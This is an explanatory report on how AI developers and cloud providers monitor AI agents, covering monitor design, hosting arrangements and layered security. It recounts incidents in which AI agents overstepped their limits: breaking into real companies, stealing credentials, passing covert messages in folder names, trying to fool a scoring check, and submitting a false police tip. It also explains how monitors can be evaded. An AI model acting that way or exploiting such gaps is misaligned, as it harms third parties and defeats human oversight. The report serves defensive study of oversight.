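However, the transcripts were not a complete record of the damage. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret it had discovered. Investigators still need evidence from the target to know whether a break-in succeeded.

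### How a transcript monitor works

No developer can have people read every transcript, so automated systems do most of the reviewing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (in Spanish) explain it in more detail.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a program. The agent cannot open a file it needs, finds another team's password in a shared folder and uses it.

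Probes on the agent's activations score the run first. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. Runs that score above the threshold go to a more careful reviewer, along with a random 5% of the traffic that the probes have not flagged.

The random sample lets OpenAI estimate what the probes miss. If the reviewer found 50 harmful runs in the sample, there would probably be about 1,000 in all the unflagged traffic. But it is a poor way to catch rare events. If the probes missed a new kind of misbehaviour in ten runs, the sample would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of them. OpenAI sends its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer instead of relying on the probes.

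The reviewer is another AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. In the example, nothing in the request to repair the program permits the agent to use another team's password, so the reviewer should flag that action.

For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, the reviewer checks the run at the end of each turn. It also checks whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Checking then is sensible because the summary might leave out the password.

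When the reviewer raises a flag, an AI agent investigates it. This investigator can look up the purpose of a test, read the agent's history across several context windows and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It might discover that the other team had shared its password for exactly this use, which would make the flag a false alarm. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. Security investigators look for cases that may require someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox, while alignment investigators look for behaviour that researchers should study.

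For sensitive workloads, the system also compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before it alerts a person. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, with a target of notifying them within 30 minutes. They must then judge whether the alert is right, and they can end the experiment.

### Coverage, errors and costs

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. Diario TI adds that the system covers all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its offline monitoring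 to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Readers can learn from coverage how many transcripts go through a monitor, but little about how many harmful ones get past it. To calculate an error rate, a developer needs a set of transcripts in which it already knows which are harmful. Past incidents provide a few such transcripts. Anthropic tested its new detectors on the cases in its October 2026 post, and they blocked all of them, but it had introduced the detectors in response to those cases. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, and its current monitors raised an alarm before the break-in, but this test has a similar weakness, and no outsider has published a validation of it.

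A real incident in September 2026 is better evidence. During training, a model exploited an error in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the internet from a closed environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This shows that the system can work during a live run, but not how many other incidents the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

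The number of flags can also be very large. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, the first pass selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer review. At one minute each, a person would need roughly 77 years of full-time work to read them. Anthropic analysed what had happened with its own models and with tools for examining a model's internals.

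OpenAI describes the compute needed to monitor Astra's outside users as "significant" but gives no figure. The amount can grow quickly if a reviewer rereads the whole run after every turn. If an agent takes 100 turns and produces 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) in each, the reviewer would have to process 5.05 million tokens to check 100,000. Reading only the latest ten turns each time would reduce that to 955,000, but the reviewer could miss a plan that the agent carried out over fifty turns. Reusing earlier computation reduces the compute needed, and probes that use little compute can reduce the number of runs that need a full review.

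### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Much of this depends on the model writing down what it is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safety documentation, as quoted by Gizmodo, called the change a "substantial decrease". A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that described chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

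OpenAI bases its concern largely on tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

The lower count may well reflect better behaviour, but it doesn't prove it. A monitor that relies on written reasoning would also raise fewer flags if the model revealed less in that reasoning. To find out why the count fell, the developer would have to check tool calls, activations and what happened on the systems the agent used. OpenAI also sees a need for auditing methods that look beyond chain of thought.

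A developer can make the problem worse during training. If it penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model might learn to leave out the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

### Transcripts that nobody reads

A developer can hold a clear record of an incident for months without knowing about it. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

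Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

The assigned task was vague enough that people could disagree about whether it included submitting forms. But it's hard to imagine that Anthropic wanted its model to give the police false information about a murder, and a reviewer who read the transcript would easily have recognised the problem.

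Anthropic also took months to find more serious incidents. On 23 July 2026, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing transcripts from them. The earliest incidents it found dated from April. The evaluations had run without the classifiers and monitoring it usually applies to released models. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were also inactive in the July evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

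Developers have a reason to turn off some safeguards in these tests. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests would prevent them from measuring what the model can do. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person, unless someone responds to an alert by stopping the test.

Other warnings come from outside the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic received a tip and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained that model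 within 90 minutes of learning about the access, so most of the delay came before it knew.

After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably caught such behaviour. Offline monitoring, which examines transcripts after the fact, could shorten a ten-week gap, but it can't stop an agent from submitting a form.

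### The developer as its own judge

The developer produces this evidence, stores it and decides what it means. It also bears many of the consequences of a serious finding, which can delay a model, drive away customers or bring in regulators. To avoid these consequences, a developer could search less carefully, describe an incident as minor or keep it secret.

Anthropic's October 2026 post shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a developer's account of incidents. The company judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Those are good reasons, but readers still have to rely on Anthropic's assessment. Publishing the post counts in the company's favour, because it was embarrassing and much of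 what it disclosed might otherwise have stayed hidden.

Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to look. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, eight weeks of access to transcripts and employees to review the company's cybersecurity incidents. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside examination of OpenAI's monitoring, but the 61-page report from that examination remains internal.

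The police in Philadelphia found the false tip in the website's own records, so they did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of it. But for an undeclared training run, or a break-in that the victim has not noticed, the compute provider may hold the only records outside the developer's control.

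## How the hosting arrangement changes who can see what

What a compute provider can record depends on how the developer hosts its work. A provider that rents out confidential virtual machines can count the bytes that leave them but can't read their memory. A provider that runs a managed model service may store every prompt customers send to the model, while the developer that trained the model has no access to those prompts.

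The table shows who can technically see what under seven arrangements. "Account data" means the records of who pays for the machines or the service. Contracts such as AWS's customer agreement often allow less access than is technically possible.

| Arrangement | Account data | Network traffic | Machine memory | Prompts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Provider | Provider sees flows; tenant sees contents | Tenant; provider only with special hardware | Tenant |
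| Ordinary virtual machine | Provider | Provider sees flows; tenant sees contents | Tenant; provider can read main memory | Tenant; provider might find fragments in memory |
| Confidential virtual machine | Provider | Provider sees flows; tenant sees contents | Tenant only | Tenant |
| Managed model service | Cloud company that sells the service | Company that operates the model; cloud company sees flows on its own network | Company that operates the model | Company that operates the model; sometimes the developer too |
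| Rented sandbox or outside evaluator | Sandbox company or evaluator | Sandbox company or evaluator | Sandbox company or evaluator | Developer; evaluator if the developer shares them |
| Developer-owned data centre | Developer | Developer; network carriers see flows outside the site | Developer | Developer |
| Open-weight model run by a third party | Third party's compute provider | Third party; its provider sees flows | Depends on how the third party rents | Third party, but not the model's developer |

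### Bare metal and ordinary virtual machines

On bare-metal servers, the provider has no hypervisor but still has its billing, power and network records. To learn which programs are running, it needs the tenant's cooperation or a separate device in the server, such as the network card that runs NVIDIA's Argus.

An ordinary virtual machine runs on the provider's hypervisor, which can read main memory and copy disks. A prompt passes through main memory on its way to the GPU, so a provider that searched memory at the right moment could find pieces of it. This would be a poor way to monitor an agent over many hours, but it could help an investigator who already knew which machine to examine. The same access would help a dishonest provider employee, or an intruder who had taken over the hypervisor, steal the tenant's data.

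### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential computing removes this access. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the server's processor creates an encryption key that stays inside the chip and uses it to encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory. The hypervisor still starts the machine and assigns it memory, but if it reads that memory, it gets only encrypted data. A GPU that supports confidential computing establishes another key with the software inside the virtual machine, so data travels between them encrypted. The GPU also blocks attempts from outside to read its memory.

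A dishonest provider could claim to offer all this and run an ordinary virtual machine instead. Attestation lets the tenant check. It is a signed statement from the hardware of what software is running, and it works as follows:

1. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The tenant, or anyone else who wants to check, sends the machine a random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a private key. The chip's manufacturer has issued a certificate for that key.
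4. The person checking verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one they expect. They also confirm that the random number is the one they sent, which rules out an old statement that someone has replayed.

A developer can keep its weights encrypted on disk and release the key only after this check succeeds. The provider's staff then can't copy the weights or read users' conversations, unless a hardware flaw lets someone bypass the encryption. This would be useful to a company like Anthropic, which rents a data centre from its rival SpaceXAI.

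The tradeoff is that the provider can no longer independently confirm what happens inside the machine. If an agent broke into another company's server and the developer denied it or had lost the transcript, the provider's flow records would show the connection but not which commands the agent ran.

The provider keeps its billing records, flow records, control plane logs and any power readings it takes outside the machine. It loses memory scans, lists of running programs and any GPU counters the tenant does not pass on. This may be an acceptable loss for an undeclared training run, since chip-hours and power still give a rough idea of the job's size. It is more serious for an agent that has gone outside its task, because the remaining records rarely show what the agent was supposed to be doing.

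Attestation could restore some of the provider's view. The two companies could agree on a small monitoring program that reports, for example, which programs open outside connections. The tenant would build it into the machine's software, and the hash would show that it was present when the machine started. But the hash does not change if an agent installs new software later, so the two companies would also have to prevent the agent and the tenant from switching the monitor off.

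### Managed model services

Who can read customers' prompts in a managed model service depends mainly on which company operates the model. The documentation of the three largest cloud companies shows several different arrangements:

| Model and service | Who stores prompts | Who looks for abuse | What reaches the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, if a classifier flags them | AWS | No prompts or outputs |
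| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS stores all of them | AWS, including its staff | No prompts or outputs |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, for a sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft, including its staff | No prompts or outputs |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Azure or its own infrastructure | Anthropic | Flagged content and classifier scores |
| Claude Fable and GPT Astra on Google Cloud | Google stores all of them | Google's staff; automated tools from Google and the developer | Unclear |

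#### Amazon Bedrock

When a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, AWS copies the software into accounts that its Bedrock team operates, one for each developer in each region. The developer cannot enter these accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the prompts or the model's answers.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the rules for data retention and staff access as of November 2026. For OpenAI's models, except the open-weight ones, if AWS's classifiers flag traffic, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Both Fable versions use the same underlying models as Anthropic's restricted Mythos line, but with additional safeguards.

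Anthropic requires human review of how customers use Fable 5 on Bedrock, but does not carry it out. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers make human review a condition of access, and Bedrock rejects requests to Fable 5 from customers who have not agreed to it. AWS can therefore see how people use Fable 5 on Bedrock when Anthropic cannot. The documentation states that AWS may question or suspend a customer, but does not specify what AWS must tell Anthropic about serious misuse. If Anthropic never learns about a successful attack on its safeguards, it can't fix the weakness for customers elsewhere.

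These rules have changed quickly. InfoQ (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available on Bedrock for three days in June, during which some customers turned on a setting for sharing data with the model's developer. AWS then withdrew the model at the request of Anthropic, which cited a US export control directive. By October, Fable 5 was available again, and AWS had made the sharing setting a legacy option that shares nothing. The June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also allowed AWS to send developers summary measurements from its classifiers, but not the prompts themselves. The November version does not mention this.

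#### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the same service, Foundry, but operates only OpenAI's. In documentation from May 2026, Microsoft says that customers' prompts are not available to OpenAI. Automated systems look for signs of abuse and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review. Other AI models do most of this reviewing, and authorised Microsoft employees review samples where necessary. Some customers can get approval to turn off storage and human review, which leaves only the automated checks.

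With Claude, the roles are reversed. Microsoft describes Anthropic as the company that operates the inference and processes the data. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lets customers run some models on either Azure or Anthropic's own infrastructure. If they choose Azure, stored prompts remain there, but Anthropic's safety systems flag content and Anthropic reviews the results. Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's systems. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, where Microsoft mainly handles access and billing.

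#### Google Cloud

Google's service, formerly called Vertex AI, is now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud says Google does not log prompts to other companies' models by default, except for those it designates as "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google stores all prompts and responses for these models for up to 30 days, and authorised Google employees may read flagged prompts. In August 2026, Google Cloud named only itself as running the automated tools that search these logs. The November version also names the models' developers.

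It is unclear how much data Anthropic receives. Google tells customers that they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that data from Google's service stays in Google Cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs inside Google Cloud and send out only alerts, but neither company's page explains this. A customer or auditor would need to ask where a prompt is stored and who can open it.

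#### Patterns across many requests

Storing prompts for 30 days lets the reviewer compare them. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A classifier that checks each prompt separately and then discards it could miss the pattern.

Many banks and hospitals object to storing prompts with another company. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic responds with a plan to let customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems would search the records and send alerts to the customer, and Anthropic's staff would not need to read anything.

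Alerting the customer should work well when someone has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer wants to know. It is less effective if the customer's own managers are misusing the model, since they may receive the alert about themselves. Anthropic has not yet introduced the system for everyone. Eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until 31 December 2026, so neither AWS nor Anthropic has records of that use to compare.

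### Developer-owned data centres and open-weight models

A developer that owns its data centre holds every record in the table. This makes it easier to connect a strange network flow to the agent that caused it, provided the company's teams share their data. But a regulator who doubts the developer's account has few other sources to check it against. The electricity company knows how much power the site uses, and network carriers know roughly how much data enters and leaves, but neither can tell what a particular server did.

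The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download, and receives no prompts, reasoning or network data from the machines they run it on. The company running the model can see everything, and its compute provider sees whatever the rental arrangement allows. Someone who wants to misuse the model can run it themselves and keep no transcripts, in which case the compute provider may be the only other company with any evidence.

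Cloud companies also offer open-weight models as managed services. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that when Microsoft runs such a model, it doesn't share prompts or outputs with the developer, but may share the customer's contact details and usage volume. Customers can also run the model on dedicated virtual machines that they manage, or download it and run it elsewhere. They are then responsible for monitoring what the model does.

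### The evaluations at Irregular

A developer may also have its model work in an environment that another company built. Irregular, for example, builds and runs cybersecurity tests for several AI developers. Its environments contained the machines that the models were supposed to attack, while the developers had the transcripts of what the models did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when the two companies misunderstood each other. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which Claude had to break into another machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet and neither company realised it. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look.

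Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents:

- **A real company with a fictional company's name.** In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its practice target but found a real company whose website address matched the target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the company was real and carried on.
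- **A malicious software package.** Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- **A search for other targets.** An internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

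#### What each party could have seen

Anthropic had the prompts, the commands and Claude's written reasoning. A reviewer could have compared the claim that there was no internet access with Claude's successful visits to public websites. But for most evaluations, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only after the runs had finished. It later identified evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, as the gap in its monitoring.

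Irregular could have checked the network settings and logs. In a sealed test, any connection from the test machines to a public address, other than the connection to the model, is a sign that something is wrong. Irregular could have blocked or flagged all such connections without judging whether the model's behaviour was suspicious. This would have avoided most of the false alarms that a provider gets when searching millions of ordinary connections, and the scan of 9,000 targets would have been especially easy to notice.

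If Irregular rented the machines from a cloud company, that company could also have had flow records showing the scan. But it would not have known that the machines were supposed to be offline unless Irregular had told it which connections to expect.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, but PyPI could not have known from the package alone that an AI model in a test had written it.

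Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, so there would have been time to intervene. Even an hourly check of the network logs might have revealed the open connection before some of the break-ins, although the package was online for only an hour, which would have left little time to respond.

Network logs would have been particularly useful in the Mythos 5 case. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the transcripts, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and miss the incident. A rule that checks for public network addresses could not have been misled this way because it does not take the model's reasoning as input.

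#### Later counts and other developers

In August, while preparing transcripts for METR's outside review, Anthropic found a group of runs that its July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. This brought the total to seven runs. A much larger search then found no other cases as serious. Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts sooner if it had had an accurate record from Irregular of which environments had internet access.

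Irregular was also testing models for other developers. The newsletter techtrenches.dev, which collected the companies' statements, counts nine intrusions at Irregular across four developers:

| Developer | Intrusions | When the developer disclosed or confirmed them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 30 July and 9 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 4 August 2026 |
| Meta | 1 | 5 August 2026 |
| Google | 3 | 18 September 2026 |

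OpenAI's case also involved a fictional target whose name matched a real website. Google's Gemini reached three companies in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in public code repositories in the other two. Google reported that the model stopped each time. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July.

Each developer could find only its own model's incidents in its transcripts. Irregular, which worked with all four, was the only company that could have noticed they had the same problem. A shared evaluator can therefore detect a fault that looks isolated to each customer, but a single mistake in its set-up can also affect several developers.

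Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators of models with reduced safeguards to watch the models' reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. Evaluators can do this only if the developer lets them read the reasoning. The monitoring also requires knowing which systems the test allows the model to attack.

### Work spread over several providers

Developers may use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips. Each provider then sees only part of the evidence.

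Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100 GPUs from one provider for 60 days, then moves the partly trained model to a second provider and later a third, renting the same number of GPUs for the same time at each. If the GPUs reach 40% of their peak speed, the developer performs about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations at each site. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But each provider sees only about 41% of the threshold, so a warning set at half the threshold would not go off at any of them.

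If a developer copied a model from one compute provider to another, the first provider would see the data leave for a competitor's cloud. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would account for at least two terabytes or so of that traffic. To rule out theft, the first provider would need to ask the developer or learn from the second provider that the same customer had received the file.

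An agent's model may also run on one company's GPUs while its commands run in another company's sandbox. The first company's hardware records show inference, and the second company sees network connections and perhaps which programs run. Neither necessarily knows the task, so a monitor that covers only one company may treat a break-in as ordinary activity. The developer can link the activity at both companies if it keeps a complete transcript.

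Misuse spread across managed services is harder to detect, because even the developer may lack some of the prompts. An attacker might send 300 variations of a forbidden request to the same Claude model, 100 each through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own service. If each company's detector needed 150 similar prompts to recognise the attack, none would raise an alarm. Anthropic could combine its own 100 with any that Google shared, but AWS would keep the 100 sent through Bedrock.

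## Where layered cloud security fails for AI workloads

Cloud companies and their customers usually layer several safeguards, each meant to catch some of what the others miss. An intruder with a stolen password may still need a login code from the owner's phone, and a program that escapes its virtual machine may still be blocked by a firewall. If these barriers fail, a detector may notice the unusual traffic and alert someone.

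Suppose a sandbox, a firewall and an alerting system each miss 10% of an agent's attempts to escape a closed environment. If their misses are independent, only one in 1,000 attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three.

Real layers often have something in common, such as an administrator's account, a password store or a piece of software, and a weakness there can defeat all of them at once. Let c be the share of attempts that use such a weakness. For each layer to miss 10% overall, it must miss a share p = (0.1 − c) / (1 − c) of the other attempts. If those other misses are independent, the total share that gets through is:

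c + (1 − c) × p³

| Attempts that use the shared weakness | Missed by each layer | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1%, or about 1 in 93 |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0%, or about 1 in 20 |
| 9% | 10% | 9.0%, or about 1 in 11 |

A company that tested its layers one at a time would measure the same 10% in every row. It would have to test them together to learn which row applied to it.

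If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Those attempts would also trigger about 900 alerts, so a persistent agent should be easy to catch if someone understands the alerts and acts on them.

### Warnings before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In the tests that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI ran each agent in its own container with no direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet.

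The trouble began earlier, in training, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt left a file there. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes there, such as a request for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory.

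| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program probes machines for open connections | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory stopped working under the agents' heavy use | Staff found that agents had taken it over, shut it down and rebuilt it |
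| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual identity requests linked to Artifactory | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
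| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

On 27 June, responders traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI reports that it found evidence of this only after the outage.

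OpenAI responded more thoroughly to the outage. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the requests they had exploited and reported the flaw to JFrog. But the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. They also started a new message board, this time writing their messages in folder names.

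In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running a command on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access in several clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's detection system, which uses an AI model to sort security alerts, found the intrusion by connecting several alerts. The attack took place largely over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face improved its alerting so that a serious signal would page someone within minutes on any day.

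The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. By the time OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud service, taken full control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. After the alert, the agents did more damage inside OpenAI's own systems than OpenAI had previously seen from them.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because an attacker had stolen them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. The companies connected this evidence nine days after agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face.

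### What the outside investigators found

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents had done from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

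About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 22% of ExploitGym that no model had solved.

Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret answers to their tasks. They held the answers back because they expected the scoring system to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They spent much of their later effort looking for a way to fool that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated answers.

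One long-running agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided further. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found nine agents that had received work originating with this coordinator. Someone reading a single transcript might therefore see only a small technical job, such as checking which machines a network connection can reach.

The attack lost much of its force by chance. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the following day.

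OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed on its questions with the investigators. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

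### How the agents got past the layers

Many cloud safeguards are designed to keep outsiders out of a customer's account and to isolate customers from one another. Here the threat began in a job that OpenAI had launched on its own machines, so the agents started inside the first of these barriers. Their task called for hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous cyber work.

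On the night of 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory, which the network rules allowed it to use.

Artifactory connected layers that OpenAI had intended to keep separate. The containers had to reach it, and it had to reach the internet. It also connected the runs to each other, because JFrog did not design it to hide one user's activity from other users. In the formula, c represents this kind of shared weakness, where a single permitted service weakens several barriers.

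The agents also used credentials that the systems accepted as genuine. They built the first message board with the ordinary Artifactory credential that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created load balancers in OpenAI's cloud environment. A load balancer accepts traffic from the internet and distributes it among servers, and engineers create them routinely. In the cloud company's control plane logs, these requests could have looked like OpenAI changing its own network.

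Many runs used the same Artifactory credential. A log that records only the credential can't show which run made a request, so a responder who wanted to stop one agent might have had to stop them all or search the transcripts. OpenAI has not described how much this slowed its staff. It removed the shared credential from new workloads after the outage and lists poor attribution of network activity among the risks its controls were supposed to address.

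OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June. A likely reason is that a port sweep looks normal during a hacking test. The responders could tell the traffic came from ExploitGym, which may have made it seem harmless even though it had spread beyond the assigned target. Hugging Face had the opposite problem when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

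An agent can misuse one customer's software without breaking the cloud platform beneath it. Modal, a cloud company, hosted a customer's application that ran code submitted by anyone on the internet, without requiring a login. Agents took control of the customer's container and attacked Hugging Face from it. Modal says that its platform and the isolation between customers held and that no other customer's workload was affected, but the container could still send traffic to Hugging Face.

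Each of these failures can look like ordinary activity, so a monitoring team needs to know what else to look for:

| Failure | What it may look like | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The threat starts inside an authorised workload | A job the developer launched | Connections or commands that the task does not need |
| Agents use valid credentials | An employee or program doing its work | A credential used from a new place or for a new purpose |
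| Many runs share a credential | One very busy user | Requests that staff cannot trace to a particular run |
| A permitted service connects two layers | Software downloads | Requests to sites that host no packages, or messages in file and folder names |
| Security tests generate hostile traffic | A test going as planned | Scans of machines outside the assigned target |
| Someone misuses a customer's container | The customer's own application | Outgoing traffic that the application has no reason to send |

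Damage is not a reliable sign that an agent is making destructive requests. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the action. A detector triggered only by deleted machines or disks would have missed those requests.

### Whether a cloud provider raised an alarm

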